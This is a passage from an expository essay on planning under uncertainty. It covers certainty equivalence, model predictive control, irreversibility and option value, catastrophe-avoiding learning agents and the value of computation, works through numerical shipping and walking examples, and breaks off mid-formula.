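A planner can also go wrong by misjudging future conditions. Herbert Simon faced this problem in the 1950s at a paint factory near Pittsburgh. The historian Judy Klein describes how he, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth worked under a US Navy contract to find rules for setting the factory's production and workforce each month. The factory regularly made about 1,500 items, most of which had seasonal sales. The team had no electronic computer and lacked the data to give a probability for every level of future demand.

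Simon's solution, published in 1956, was a theorem now called certainty equivalence. Under three conditions, the best first action is the one the planner would take if every unknown quantity were certain to equal its expected value. Costs must be quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of each quantity. The situation must respond linearly to what the planner does. And the uncertainty must be additive, so that chance adds something to the outcome without changing how well the planner's actions work. The Dutch economist Henri Theil extended the result in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957).

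A small shipping problem shows why it works. A supplier sends a shipment u₁ to a shop today, before anyone knows the demand D, and a second shipment u₂ after seeing D. A negative shipment means that the shop sends goods back. The supplier wants to minimise

u₁² + u₂² + (D − u₁ − u₂)²,

where the last term is the penalty for leaving the shop with too little or too much.

1. Start with the second shipment. Once D is known, the best u₂ is half of what is still missing, (D − u₁)/2.
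2. With that choice, the second and third terms come to (D − u₁)²/2 together.
3. The first shipment must therefore minimise u₁² plus the average of (D − u₁)²/2.
4. The answer is u₁ = E[D]/3, where E[D] is the expected demand. The spread of D doesn't appear in it.

If demand is certain to be 30, the supplier sends 10 now and 10 later and leaves the shop 10 short, at a cost of 300. If demand is instead equally likely to be 0 or 60, the best first shipment is still 10. The supplier then sends 25 more if demand turns out to be 60, and the shop returns 5 if it is 0. The average cost rises to 750, but no other first shipment would lower it. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* demonstrates the same pattern in a computed example with no end date. Raising the noise from zero to a high level increased the cost but did not change the decision rule.

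Re-evaluating the plan before the second shipment is essential. In the uncertain case, a supplier who fixed both shipments at 10 in advance would pay 1,200 on average, compared with 750 for one who waits to see the demand. Both send the same first shipment, so the whole difference of 450 comes from re-evaluation.

In a paper for *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil explained how this reduces the planner's work. Finding the best full plan is generally hard, but under the theorem's conditions the planner doesn't need one. They can use expected values, solve for the first decision, and do the same a year later, because "by that time the second period will have become the first". The walker would plan a single route for the expected conditions, with no alternatives for closed streets, but would still have to forecast conditions on the later streets and work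 out the whole expected path.

At the paint factory, setting up the rule took three hours with a desk calculator, and each month's decision took five minutes. The team that designed the rule compared it with six years of the factory's past results and calculated that it would have cut costs by 8.5%, though a trial might have come out differently. They also found that estimating the factory's costs at double or half their true value would have raised the resulting costs by only 11%.

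### Where the forecast is not enough

When the economist Wassily Leontief questioned Theil at the study week, Theil agreed that, in general, deciding step by step can give worse results and even the first decision can be wrong, though the quadratic and linear case is an exception.

Planning on the average effect of an action can give the wrong answer when the planner is unsure how large that effect will be. Suppose a room is 10 degrees too cold, and turning the dial up by one degree warms it by one degree on average, with a standard deviation of half a degree. A planner who wants the smallest average squared error should turn the dial up by 8 degrees, not 10, because a bigger turn also makes the outcome more uncertain. William Brainard proved a result of this kind in 1967, but it isn't a general rule of caution. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026),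 a review of research on monetary policy, cites work in which the case for a smaller response is clear only if the uncertain quantities are uncorrelated.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, examined the same difficulty for a central bank choosing a path of interest rates. They first assumed that the bank knows how the economy responds and takes the public by surprise each period. The best path chosen once, in advance, is then the average of the paths that a bank re-optimising every period would follow. Likewise, the second shipment is 25 or −5, which averages to the 10 in the fixed plan. If the bank has to estimate the response from data, the best fixed path no longer matches that average. New data change the estimates, and the bank's own moves affect what it will learn. A bank that simply re-optimises each period ignores how its moves affect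 what it will learn, so it misses any benefit from experimenting.

The theorem also fails when the planner's actions are limited. Suppose the supplier's van holds only 20, so the second shipment of 25 is impossible. The best first shipment rises from 10 to about 11.4, because the supplier should allow for the chance that the van will be too small. A plan based on the expected demand of 30 leaves out this risk, because the van can carry the second shipment which that demand would require. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that, with such limits, the method is still optimal for a single decision, but for longer plans it is optimal only from some starting positions.

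The error adds only about half a percent to the cost here, since sending 10 costs 775 on average and sending 11.4 costs about 771. In *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) derived upper limits on this kind of loss for a broad class of nonlinear problems, provided that costs and responses change smoothly. The supplier could lose more from the error if the shop couldn't return goods.

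### Errors about the distant future

Theil's planner still needs a forecast for every period up to the end. Engineers often use a shorter version called model predictive control. The controller plans a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from wherever it ends up. This rough plan works well if facts beyond the planning window have little effect on the choice of first step.

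In many problems, distant events have little bearing on today's decision. Suppose a manager wants to keep a warehouse's stock at a target level, where each day's cost is the square of the gap plus the square of the day's order, and orders can be negative. If the manager learns that 100 extra units will sell today, the best response is to order about 62 more today. If the same extra sales are due tomorrow, today's order should rise by 24. The increase is 9 units for sales two days away, half a unit for five days and 0.004 for ten. Each extra day multiplies the effect by 0.38, so a manager who is badly wrong about next week's sales will still place nearly the right order today.

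Researchers call this exponential decay of sensitivity. Changing the data at stage j moves the best decision at stage i by at most a constant times ρ^|i − j|, where ρ is less than 1. *Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems* (2025) tests this on randomly generated linear problems with quadratic costs, where the effect of later disturbances on the first action typically decayed exponentially.

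Two further results use the decay to show how far ahead to plan. Both concern regret, which is how much worse a controller performs than a planner who knew everything from the start. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) shows that the benefit of each additional step of accurate forecast shrinks exponentially. To keep regret below a fixed level, the controller needs a forecast window that grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so doubling the task's length adds a fixed number of steps to the window. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) covers forecasts that contain errors and gives an upper limit on regret with two parts. The first part shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer. The second grows with the forecast errors, but an error about a more distant step adds exponentially less to it. If forecasts get much worse with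 distance, lengthening the window may help little.

The decay depends on the planner being able to correct course. Shin and Zavala (2021), in *Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization*, proved it under two main conditions. Controllability means, roughly, that the planner can steer from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps and with limited effort. Observability here means that any deviation shows up in the costs within a fixed number of steps. Both must hold with the same limits however long the plan is. Na and Anitescu (2019), in *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming*, relied on a similar controllability condition. Without such a condition, the decay can become slower as the problem grows, as Shin and Zavala acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive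 Control* (2020).

Shin and Zavala also simulated a drone with four rotors. They disturbed the data at one moment of the flight and measured how much the best plan changed at other moments. With normal controls, the changes were smaller at moments further in time from the disturbance. When they removed the drone's control over one of its rotations and stopped penalizing some of its deviations, the changes no longer faded. They did both at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

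Decay can also fail when one choice affects every stage. For example, the size of van a supplier buys for the whole year closely links even the first and last deliveries. The proofs also assume smooth problems and small changes, so they don't cover many choices between separate routes. If the best way to the tower crosses a bridge eight streets away and that bridge is closed, the walker may need to turn left out of the station instead of right.

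## What changes when a step cannot be undone

In the earlier examples, the supplier could take goods back and the walker could retrace a street. If a step is permanent, the planner also has to account for the choices it removes, which a plan based only on averages leaves out.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can build a plant for 100. The plant will be worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds, and the company will learn which within a year. The plant has no other use, so the company can't get its money back after building it.

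If the company builds now, the plant is worth 110 on average, for an average gain of 10. If it waits, half the time it learns that the plant is worth 180, builds it and gains 80. The other half, it doesn't build and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is therefore 40.

A planner who replaces the uncertain value with its average compares 110 with the cost of 100 and builds, which is worth 30 less than waiting. With a full refund, building now would be worth 40, the same as waiting, because the company could return a bad plant. With a refund of 70, the company would gain 80 or lose 30, which averages to a gain of 25, or 15 less than waiting.

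The difference of 30 is the option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until the company knows more. Environmental economists usually call it quasi-option value, because they had already used "option value" for something that depends on people's dislike of risk. The company here prefers to wait because waiting gives a better result on average, not because it dislikes risk. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, so the difference would be zero if any of the three were missing.

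A planner who expects to learn more should be less willing to take an irreversible step today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and they worked it out for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a wild area now or later but can't restore it. Such a planner gives preservation extra value if they allow for learning. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, took the case of a highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planning on expected values leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even when the planner is indifferent to risk. People seem to show the irreversibility effect, at least in the laboratory, where Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong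 support for Henry's result.

Waiting helps only if the information it brings is good enough to change the decision. Suppose the company will get only a forecast of whether the plant is worth 180 or 40. Waiting is worth 22.5 if the forecast is right three times in four, but only 10, the same as building at once, if it is right four times in seven. If the forecast is any less reliable, the company would build even after a bad forecast, so it gains nothing by waiting.

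Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that for an all-or-nothing choice like this one, better future information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. This is because only a planner who hasn't yet committed can use the information.

When a step cannot be undone, the planner has reason to leave later steps open but can't choose the next one casually. The planner has to look some way ahead to see which steps close off later ones.

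### Shipping without returns

Most decisions are about how much to commit. The supplier from the earlier example sends u₁ now, learns the demand D, and then sends u₂, at a total cost of u₁² + u₂² + (D − u₁ − u₂)². Suppose D is equally likely to be 0 or 24. If returns are allowed, the best first shipment is again a third of the expected demand, or 4.

Now suppose the shop can't return anything, so u₂ can't be negative.

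1. If D is 24, nothing changes. The supplier sends half of what is missing, and the second and third terms of the cost come to (24 − u₁)²/2.
2. If D is 0, the supplier would like to take back half of the first shipment but can't. The best u₂ is zero, and the penalty for the surplus is u₁².
3. Averaging the two cases and adding the cost of the first shipment gives u₁² + (24 − u₁)²/4 + u₁²/2.
4. This is smallest when u₁ = 24/7, or about 3.4.

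As with the small van, a plan based on the expected demand never runs into the new limit, so the supplier still sends 4. The mistake again adds little to the average cost, which is 124 instead of about 123.4.

Whether a planner can safely ignore irreversibility depends on how bad the irreversible outcome is. Suppose the goods are hazardous and the penalty for a surplus is ten times as high. The best first shipment falls to 0.96, with an average cost of about 138. The plan based on expected demand contains no surplus, so the higher penalty doesn't change it. The supplier still sends 4 and pays 196, about 42% more.

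Epstein found the same pattern for a producer who can order equipment early at a low price or later at a higher one, but can't return the early order. The more the producer expects to learn before the second order, the smaller the first should be.

### More steps, more chances of ruin

A rough plan can be dangerous even if all of its mistakes can be undone. On the straight road, the walker takes 100 steps on average to cover 20 streets if each step has a 60% chance of going forward and otherwise goes back. Suppose every step, in either direction, also carries a 1% chance of an accident that ends the trip for good.

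A walker who never errs takes 20 steps and arrives with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. For the rough walker, let h be the probability of ever getting one street farther than they are now.

1. The walker survives the next step with probability 0.99.
2. With probability 0.6, that step takes them forward, and they have gained the street.
3. With probability 0.4, it takes them back. They now have two streets to gain, one after the other, and the chance of gaining both is h².
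4. So h = 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.4h²).
5. This equation has two solutions, about 0.956 and 1.57. A probability can't exceed 1, so h is about 0.956.
6. The walker has to gain 20 streets in a row, and h²⁰ is about 0.40.

The rough walker arrives less than half as often as the walker who never errs. Each step carries the same risk for both, but the rough walker takes about five times as many steps. To arrive 82% of the time, the rough walker would need one-fifth of that risk, or a 0.2% chance of ruin per step.

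| Chance that a step goes forward | Chance of arriving, 0.1% ruin per step | Chance of arriving, 1% ruin per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 91% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 83% | 23% |
| 0.51 | 56% | 8% |

Moderately bad judgement does little harm on the safer road, but on the more dangerous one, increasing the chance of a forward step from 0.6 to 0.7 makes arriving about 20 percentage points more likely.

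If only the side streets are dangerous, accidents happen only on backward steps, and the walker who never errs always arrives. The rough walker takes about 40 backward steps on a completed trip and arrives about 69% of the time.

The chance of surviving a series of steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so survival is a stricter goal than doing well on average. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) builds its model around this product. In ordinary learning theory, a learner's average loss per step only has to shrink towards zero. Suppose a walker's chance of ruin is a half on the first step, a third on the second, a quarter on the third and so on. Over 99 steps the average chance of ruin is about 4%, and it keeps falling on longer trips, so the walker is learning quickly by the usual measure. But its chance of surviving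 all 99 steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on up to 99/100, which comes to 1%.

### How long it takes to get back

The walker on the straight road knows the odds, but a planner in an unfamiliar world also has to find out what its actions do. Reinforcement learning studies programs that learn from rewards which actions to take, and these programs usually find out what an action does by trying it.

A bad try does more harm the longer it takes to recover. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure recovery time with a quantity they call the diameter. The diameter, D, is the expected number of steps it takes to get from one state to another by the fastest route, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In a town, it is the expected time of the longest trip from one street corner to another, when every trip takes the fastest route.

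Their learning program, UCRL2, starts with only a list of the states and actions. It repeatedly picks the most favourable account of the world that is still plausible given what it has observed, and acts on that account until it has gathered more data. With S states and A actions per state, its regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

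Regret is again the shortfall against a planner who knew everything from the start. Since the bound grows roughly with the square root of T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any learning program, there is a world of the given size and diameter in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T), once T is large enough.

The diameter D appears in both because a learner that tries a bad action can end up in a bad part of the world and need up to D steps to get out. If getting back takes ten times as long, UCRL2 needs roughly a hundred times as many steps to guarantee the same average regret.

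A single self-locking gate makes the diameter infinite, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Jaksch and colleagues thought a finite diameter was probably necessary for any interesting result of this kind. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) makes the assumption explicit by stating that a learner can always recover after taking a wrong action once. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still studies only worlds where every state can be reached from every other. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) loosens the assumption, but its motivating problem is states that nobody can reach, such as physically impossible combinations of speed and position in a simulated car. The walker has a different problem, which is a courtyard that is easy to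 enter and impossible to leave.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why some assumption is unavoidable. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. The walker would face the same problem at two unmarked gates that lock behind whoever goes through. Trying a gate would show where it leads, but the walker could not then go back, and planning later steps better would not help.

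### An agent that has to try everything

A weaker standard is that a planner eventually does as well as it can from wherever it ends up. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard easily, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this standard is dangerous if the agent has to meet it in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

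"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" assumes that the agent's actual world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. It then proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recurring opportunities to bring about its own destruction.

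The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, say seven, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is another computable world that matches everything the agent has experienced so far, but where the eighth try brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has to become optimal in that world too, and it can't tell the two apart without trying again. So it must try an eighth time.
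4. The same reasoning applies after the eighth try and every later one, so the agent tries every course of action over and over, including the dangerous ones.
5. If each dangerous try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 500 of them with a probability below 1%, and the probability keeps falling towards zero.

The theorem is about agents with a guarantee that covers every possible world, which few real planners need. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, and so accepted a small chance of missing something wonderful for the rest of his life.

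An agent that weighs its options by their probabilities can do the same. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is an even chance that the date never comes. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the second action will never pay. Another try would be worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying and may never find out if the second action starts to pay.

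### Asking for directions

The walker at the two gates could ask someone who lives there. Asking for help is the main solution learning theorists have found for a planner who can't recognise traps in advance, but help alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that, in the worst case, a learner who asks a mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly have avoided it.

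The result improves if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes. The learner can then ask the mentor at a rate that falls to zero, while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. This also requires that advice carry over between similar situations. If a local says that one alley is safe, a nearly identical alley should be nearly as safe. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from staying safe to earning reward when some steps cannot be undone.

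Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploring to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask. They considered letting the agent explore while the mentor vetoes dangerous moves, but thought this would be less safe in complicated surroundings. A mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

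If no one is available to ask, the planner can take only steps that it can probably reverse. Cohen and colleagues list this among existing approaches. This restriction suits a rough plan because the walker only has to check whether they can get back from the next corner, but it also rules out any goal on the far side of a one-way gate.

### When waiting is the irreversible step

Waiting cost the company nothing in the plant example, but suppose a rival may take the site during the year. If the chance of losing it is q, waiting is worth 40 × (1 − q). At q = 0.5 that is 20, and the company should still wait. Above q = 0.75 it is less than 10, the value of building at once, so the company should build now even though it might regret it. Even without a rival, it should build now if the plant would earn more than 30 during the year of waiting.

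Time spent working out a full plan can be dangerous too. Suppose standing on the road is as dangerous as walking on it, with a 1% chance of ruin in the time each step takes. A walker who first works out a perfect 20-step route arrives with probability 0.99²⁰⁺ᵏ, where k is the planning time measured in steps. Once k passes 70, that is worse than the rough walker's 0.40. A careful plan helps against irreversible harm only if the planner can work it out quickly or in a safe place.

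In other cases, the planner can't add more later. The supplier whose van held only 20 had this problem, which raised the best first shipment from 10 to about 11.4. If the van is large but the shop can't return goods, the best first shipment for the same demand falls to about 8.6. With both limits, it is exactly 10 again, though a slightly smaller van would raise it above 10 and a slightly larger one would lower it below 10.

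This agrees with the general result in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985). A planner who may be unable to scale back later should invest less at first, and one who may be unable to scale up should invest more. When both risks are present, the best first investment may be smaller or larger. In climate policy, both acting and waiting can be hard to undo, because specialised equipment for cutting emissions is hard to sell and emissions can do lasting damage. The rule "avoid irreversible steps" therefore doesn't settle which to choose.

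The case for waiting also depends on the planner learning something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, used the release of genetically modified organisms to study the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and showed that the irreversibility effect can then disappear.

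Committing can even be worthwhile at an expected loss if the company learns something that improves a later decision. Suppose the plant costs 120, so that building one loses 10 on average, and the company can find out its value only by building it. If the company has a second site where a plant would be worth the same, it can wait and build there only if the first plant turns out well. The second site then yields 60 half the time, or 30 on average, so the two sites together yield 20 on average, compared with zero for never building. This is a reason to start with the smallest commitment that will show what a plant is worth.

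### Where the irreversibility effect fails

Even if waiting does no harm and information arrives by itself, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour caution. Epstein showed this with the example of a person who spreads their wealth over three periods. Money spent in the first period is gone, so saving is the flexible choice. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, the person may learn what return those savings will earn.

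Better information has two opposing effects on saving. It makes saved money more useful, because the person can invest more when returns are good. It also improves the person's overall prospects, so they can afford to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. In Epstein's model, the same number also measures how strongly they dislike uneven spending over time. Better information leads to more saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, makes no difference if it is 1, and leads to less saving if it is above 1.

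For example, suppose the person has $1,000 and access to a second-period investment that is equally likely to quadruple or to lose three-quarters of its value. First-period savings earn no interest, and the person values all three periods equally. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of learning the return in time raises first-period savings from about $719 to $738, but with a relative risk aversion of 2, it lowers them from about $711 to $703. Neither change is large in this example.

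Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a related condition for a product whose use may cause harm later. The prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back on its use earlier only if prudence, which measures the motive for precautionary saving, is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For the type of preferences Epstein used, this again means relative risk aversion below 1.

A firm can also have reason to commit more when it expects to learn more. In another of Epstein's models, a firm orders machines first and hires workers later, after getting news about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting more informative news is a reason to order fewer machines and adjust by hiring. If they can't, the firm needs machines in place to have the flexibility to profit from a high price, so expecting more informative news can be a reason to order more, even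 though the purchase is irreversible.

It is less clear how often such exceptions matter. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, later published as *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. The effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, as happens with Epstein's saver at high values. The earlier version adds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to a planner with more flexibility. This condition is met by the company deciding whether to build its plant and by the walker in front of a gate that locks.

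## How much planning is worth its cost

Planning takes time and effort, so a planner has to decide when to stop. One way is to treat each step of thinking as an action with its own value. This value of computation is how much the step is expected to improve the planner's choice, minus the loss from the time and effort it takes. The planner should keep thinking until no further step has a positive value, then act.

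*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea of weighing computation against its cost to the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good was among those who proposed it then, as a way to control how a program searches for chess moves. He later used "Type II rationality" to mean making the best possible choice of what to think about before acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalized the idea around 1990. Their agent starts with estimates of how good its options are. It can either run a computation that revises the estimates, at a cost c, or stop and take the option with the highest estimate. Its score is the value of that option minus c for each computation.

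Suppose the walker has time to try only one of two routes to the tower before it closes. The first route works on half of all days. The second is equally likely to be good, working two days in three, or bad, working one day in three. The walker's phone can simulate a random day on the second route.

Without a simulation, the walker has a 0.5 chance of arriving on time by either route. A successful simulation raises the estimate for the second route to 5/9, or about 0.556. A failed one lowers it to 4/9, and the walker takes the first route, where the chance is still 0.5. The simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail, so the walker's overall chance is the average of 0.556 and 0.5, which is 0.528. The simulation therefore adds 0.028 to the walker's chance. If arriving on time is worth $10, the walker should pay up to 28 cents for it.

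After one success, the walker should keep simulating if each simulation costs 5 cents. One more simulation can't improve the choice by itself, because another success wouldn't change it and a failure would only make the two routes equal again. But two failures in a row would change it, and that possibility is worth about 12 cents. The expected cost is only about 7 cents, because the walker needs the second extra simulation only if the first fails. Hay and colleagues point out that a planner who looks just one computation ahead tends to stop too early for this reason.

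They also proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here, knowing for certain whether the second route is good would be worth 83 cents. Each simulation costs 5 cents, so the walker should run at most about 17 on average.

Even a crude version of the rule can save a lot of search. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that looking one computation ahead can't be justified in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* applies the same reasoning to unfinished plans. It describes a program that decides when to stop and think, and how many steps of a partial plan to commit to. In several standard test problems,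 the program reached the goal sooner than the best existing methods.

### Deciding how long to think

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the planner also has to decide whether the estimate is worth making. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. Before choosing how much to save, the saver has to choose a method for deciding the amount, and before that, a method for choosing that method.

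The economist Barton Lipman replied that the ever larger problems converge to a limit problem, which includes every possible way of deliberating, and that a rational agent does whatever is best in that problem. Thorstad doubts that it has much to do with the problems that limited minds face. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and settling for something satisfactory. But this assumes that stopping is acceptable, which is the point in dispute. Settling also requires a standard for what counts as satisfactory and an order for considering options, and the saver could deliberate about both.

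Thorstad's answer is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if it is the best action, and a way of deciding is rational if it is the best way after accounting for the time and effort it takes. A sensible shortcut can therefore produce an irrational choice. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* resolves the apparent contradiction by applying "rational" to the way of deciding and "irrational" to the action. The saver doesn't have to solve the whole series of problems before acting, and it may be best not to deliberate about the higher ones at all.

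This removes the paradox but doesn't tell the saver when to stop. The planner needs a rule for stopping that somebody worked out beforehand. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, observes that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must do best in a given class of surroundings. The designer looks for that program, and the machine runs it. This search can be hard, though. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes choosing computations optimally as intractable and instead trains a program to approximate the optimal choice. The walker's equivalent is a habit, such as glancing at ordinary corners and thinking for ten minutes at any gate that might lock.

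### What a flawless plan is worth

When every step carries a 1% chance of ruin, a flawless plan raises the walker's chance of covering 20 streets from 0.40 to 0.82, a gain of 0.41 before rounding. The plan is therefore worth up to 0.41 of the value of arriving, plus the steps it saves. It saves about 41 steps on average, compared with 80 on a safe road, because many of the rough walker's trips end early. On a safe road both walkers always arrive, so the plan is worth only the steps it saves.

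The walker can settle for an imperfect plan. Suppose they value arriving as much as avoiding 1,000 steps, and they can improve their judgement in rounds by studying a map in a safe place.

| Chance that a step goes forward | Gain in chance of arriving, 1% ruin per step | Worth of the round, 1% ruin per step | Worth of the round, no ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.21 | 230 steps | 50 steps |
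| from 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 115 steps | 17 steps |
| from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.06 | 67 steps | 8 steps |
| from 0.9 to 1 | 0.04 | 43 steps | 5 steps |

If each round takes as much effort as 60 steps, the walker on the dangerous road should study for three rounds and skip the last. A walker on the safe road should set off without studying. If arriving were worth 10,000 steps, the last round would be worth about 400 steps on the dangerous road but still only 5 on the safe one.

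### Planning carefully only where it is dangerous

Danger is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose the road is safe except for one corner halfway along, where a walker has a 20% chance of ruin each time they leave without having studied it. Each time the rough walker leaves and avoids ruin, they may drift back to the corner and face the same risk again. The probability that they get away for good is 0.163 per departure, so their chance of arriving is 0.163/(0.163 + 0.2), or about 45%.

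A third policy is to study that corner, so that the walker can leave it safely, and to improvise everywhere else. This walker always arrives and takes 100 steps on average. A full plan would save another 80 steps, but the walker would also have to study the other 19 corners. At 60 steps' worth of effort per corner, that would take as much effort as walking 1,140 steps.

The selective planner has to recognise the dangerous corner before leaving it for the first time, but doesn't have to be certain. If arriving is worth 1,000 steps, failing to study the dangerous corner loses the walker about 520, while studying a harmless one wastes 60. The walker should study any corner with more than about an 11% chance of being the dangerous one. If all 20 corners look alike, each has only a 5% chance, so the walker should study none of them and accept the 45% chance of arriving. In that case, a warning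 sign would help more than any amount of planning without one.

They also have to see the danger early enough to go around it, which can mean looking several streets ahead. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a problem may need a long planning horizon only because of a handful of states, and suggests adjusting the horizon from state to state. A rough estimate of what lies beyond the horizon can help too. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a program that plans a few steps in detail and adds a learned estimate of the long-run value of the state they lead to. In one simulated task, planning five steps ahead did much better than planning one, and set off the program's safety shield less often. Planning nine steps ahead ended up no better than five.

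### Improving a good plan piece by piece

The philosopher John Pollock argued in his book *Thinking about Acting* (2006) that real agents cannot search for optimal plans and should instead adopt good ones and improve them piece by piece. Part of his case comes from his earlier work on planning programs. In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998), he considers an agent that splits its goal into parts, plans for each part separately and merges the plans. One plan may destroy something that another needs. To rule that out, the agent would have to work through the consequences of its steps given everything it knows, and in general it never reaches certainty, so an agent that insisted on certainty would never act. The agent should therefore assume that the plans are compatible, keep looking for conflicts, and go ahead if it has found none when the time comes to act.

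Like Bratman and colleagues, Pollock would leave some details open. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, his baker waits to decide whether to turn on the oven or fetch the flour first, then starts with whichever is closer at the time.

A rough plan is harder to rely on when an early step is irreversible. In one of Pollock's examples, a person who wants to light a fire needs a match and some tinder. Suppose this person is in a dark hut with only one match, and plans to find tinder by striking the match and looking around. If they realize beforehand that this would use up the match they need for the fire, they can feel along the shelves instead. Once they have struck it, they may find tinder, but improving the plan won't help because they have no match left to light it.

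Pollock is right that checking never produces certainty, but some steps deserve more of it than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden conflict, and each check would find it half the time. If a conflict would make the agent lose a goal worth 1,000, the first check is worth 50. If that check finds nothing, a second is worth about 26, and if that finds nothing, a third is worth about 14. If each check takes effort worth 20, the agent should check twice and, if it finds nothing, act with a 2.7% chance that a conflict remains. If the agent could repair the damage with effort worth 20, even the first check would be worth only 1. The agent should then act at once and fix the plan later, much as Pollock recommends.

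### When looking further ahead makes the choice worse

More planning can also lead to worse decisions, even if it takes no extra time or effort. Suppose errors in the walker's map make one route in a thousand look like a shortcut when it isn't. If the errors were independent, a walker comparing the 81 possible routes over four streets would have an 8% chance of finding a false shortcut. A walker comparing all 531,441 routes over twelve streets would almost certainly find one, and would choose it because it looks best.

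Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, made this precise for planners that estimate from data how the world works and then treat the estimate as true. Such planners usually discount later rewards, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step corresponds to looking about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps ahead. Let T be the horizon that matters for the planner's results and H the horizon it plans with. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with perfect planning is at most

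R · [(T − H) + 2H² · √(log(2·S·A·N/δ)/(2n))].

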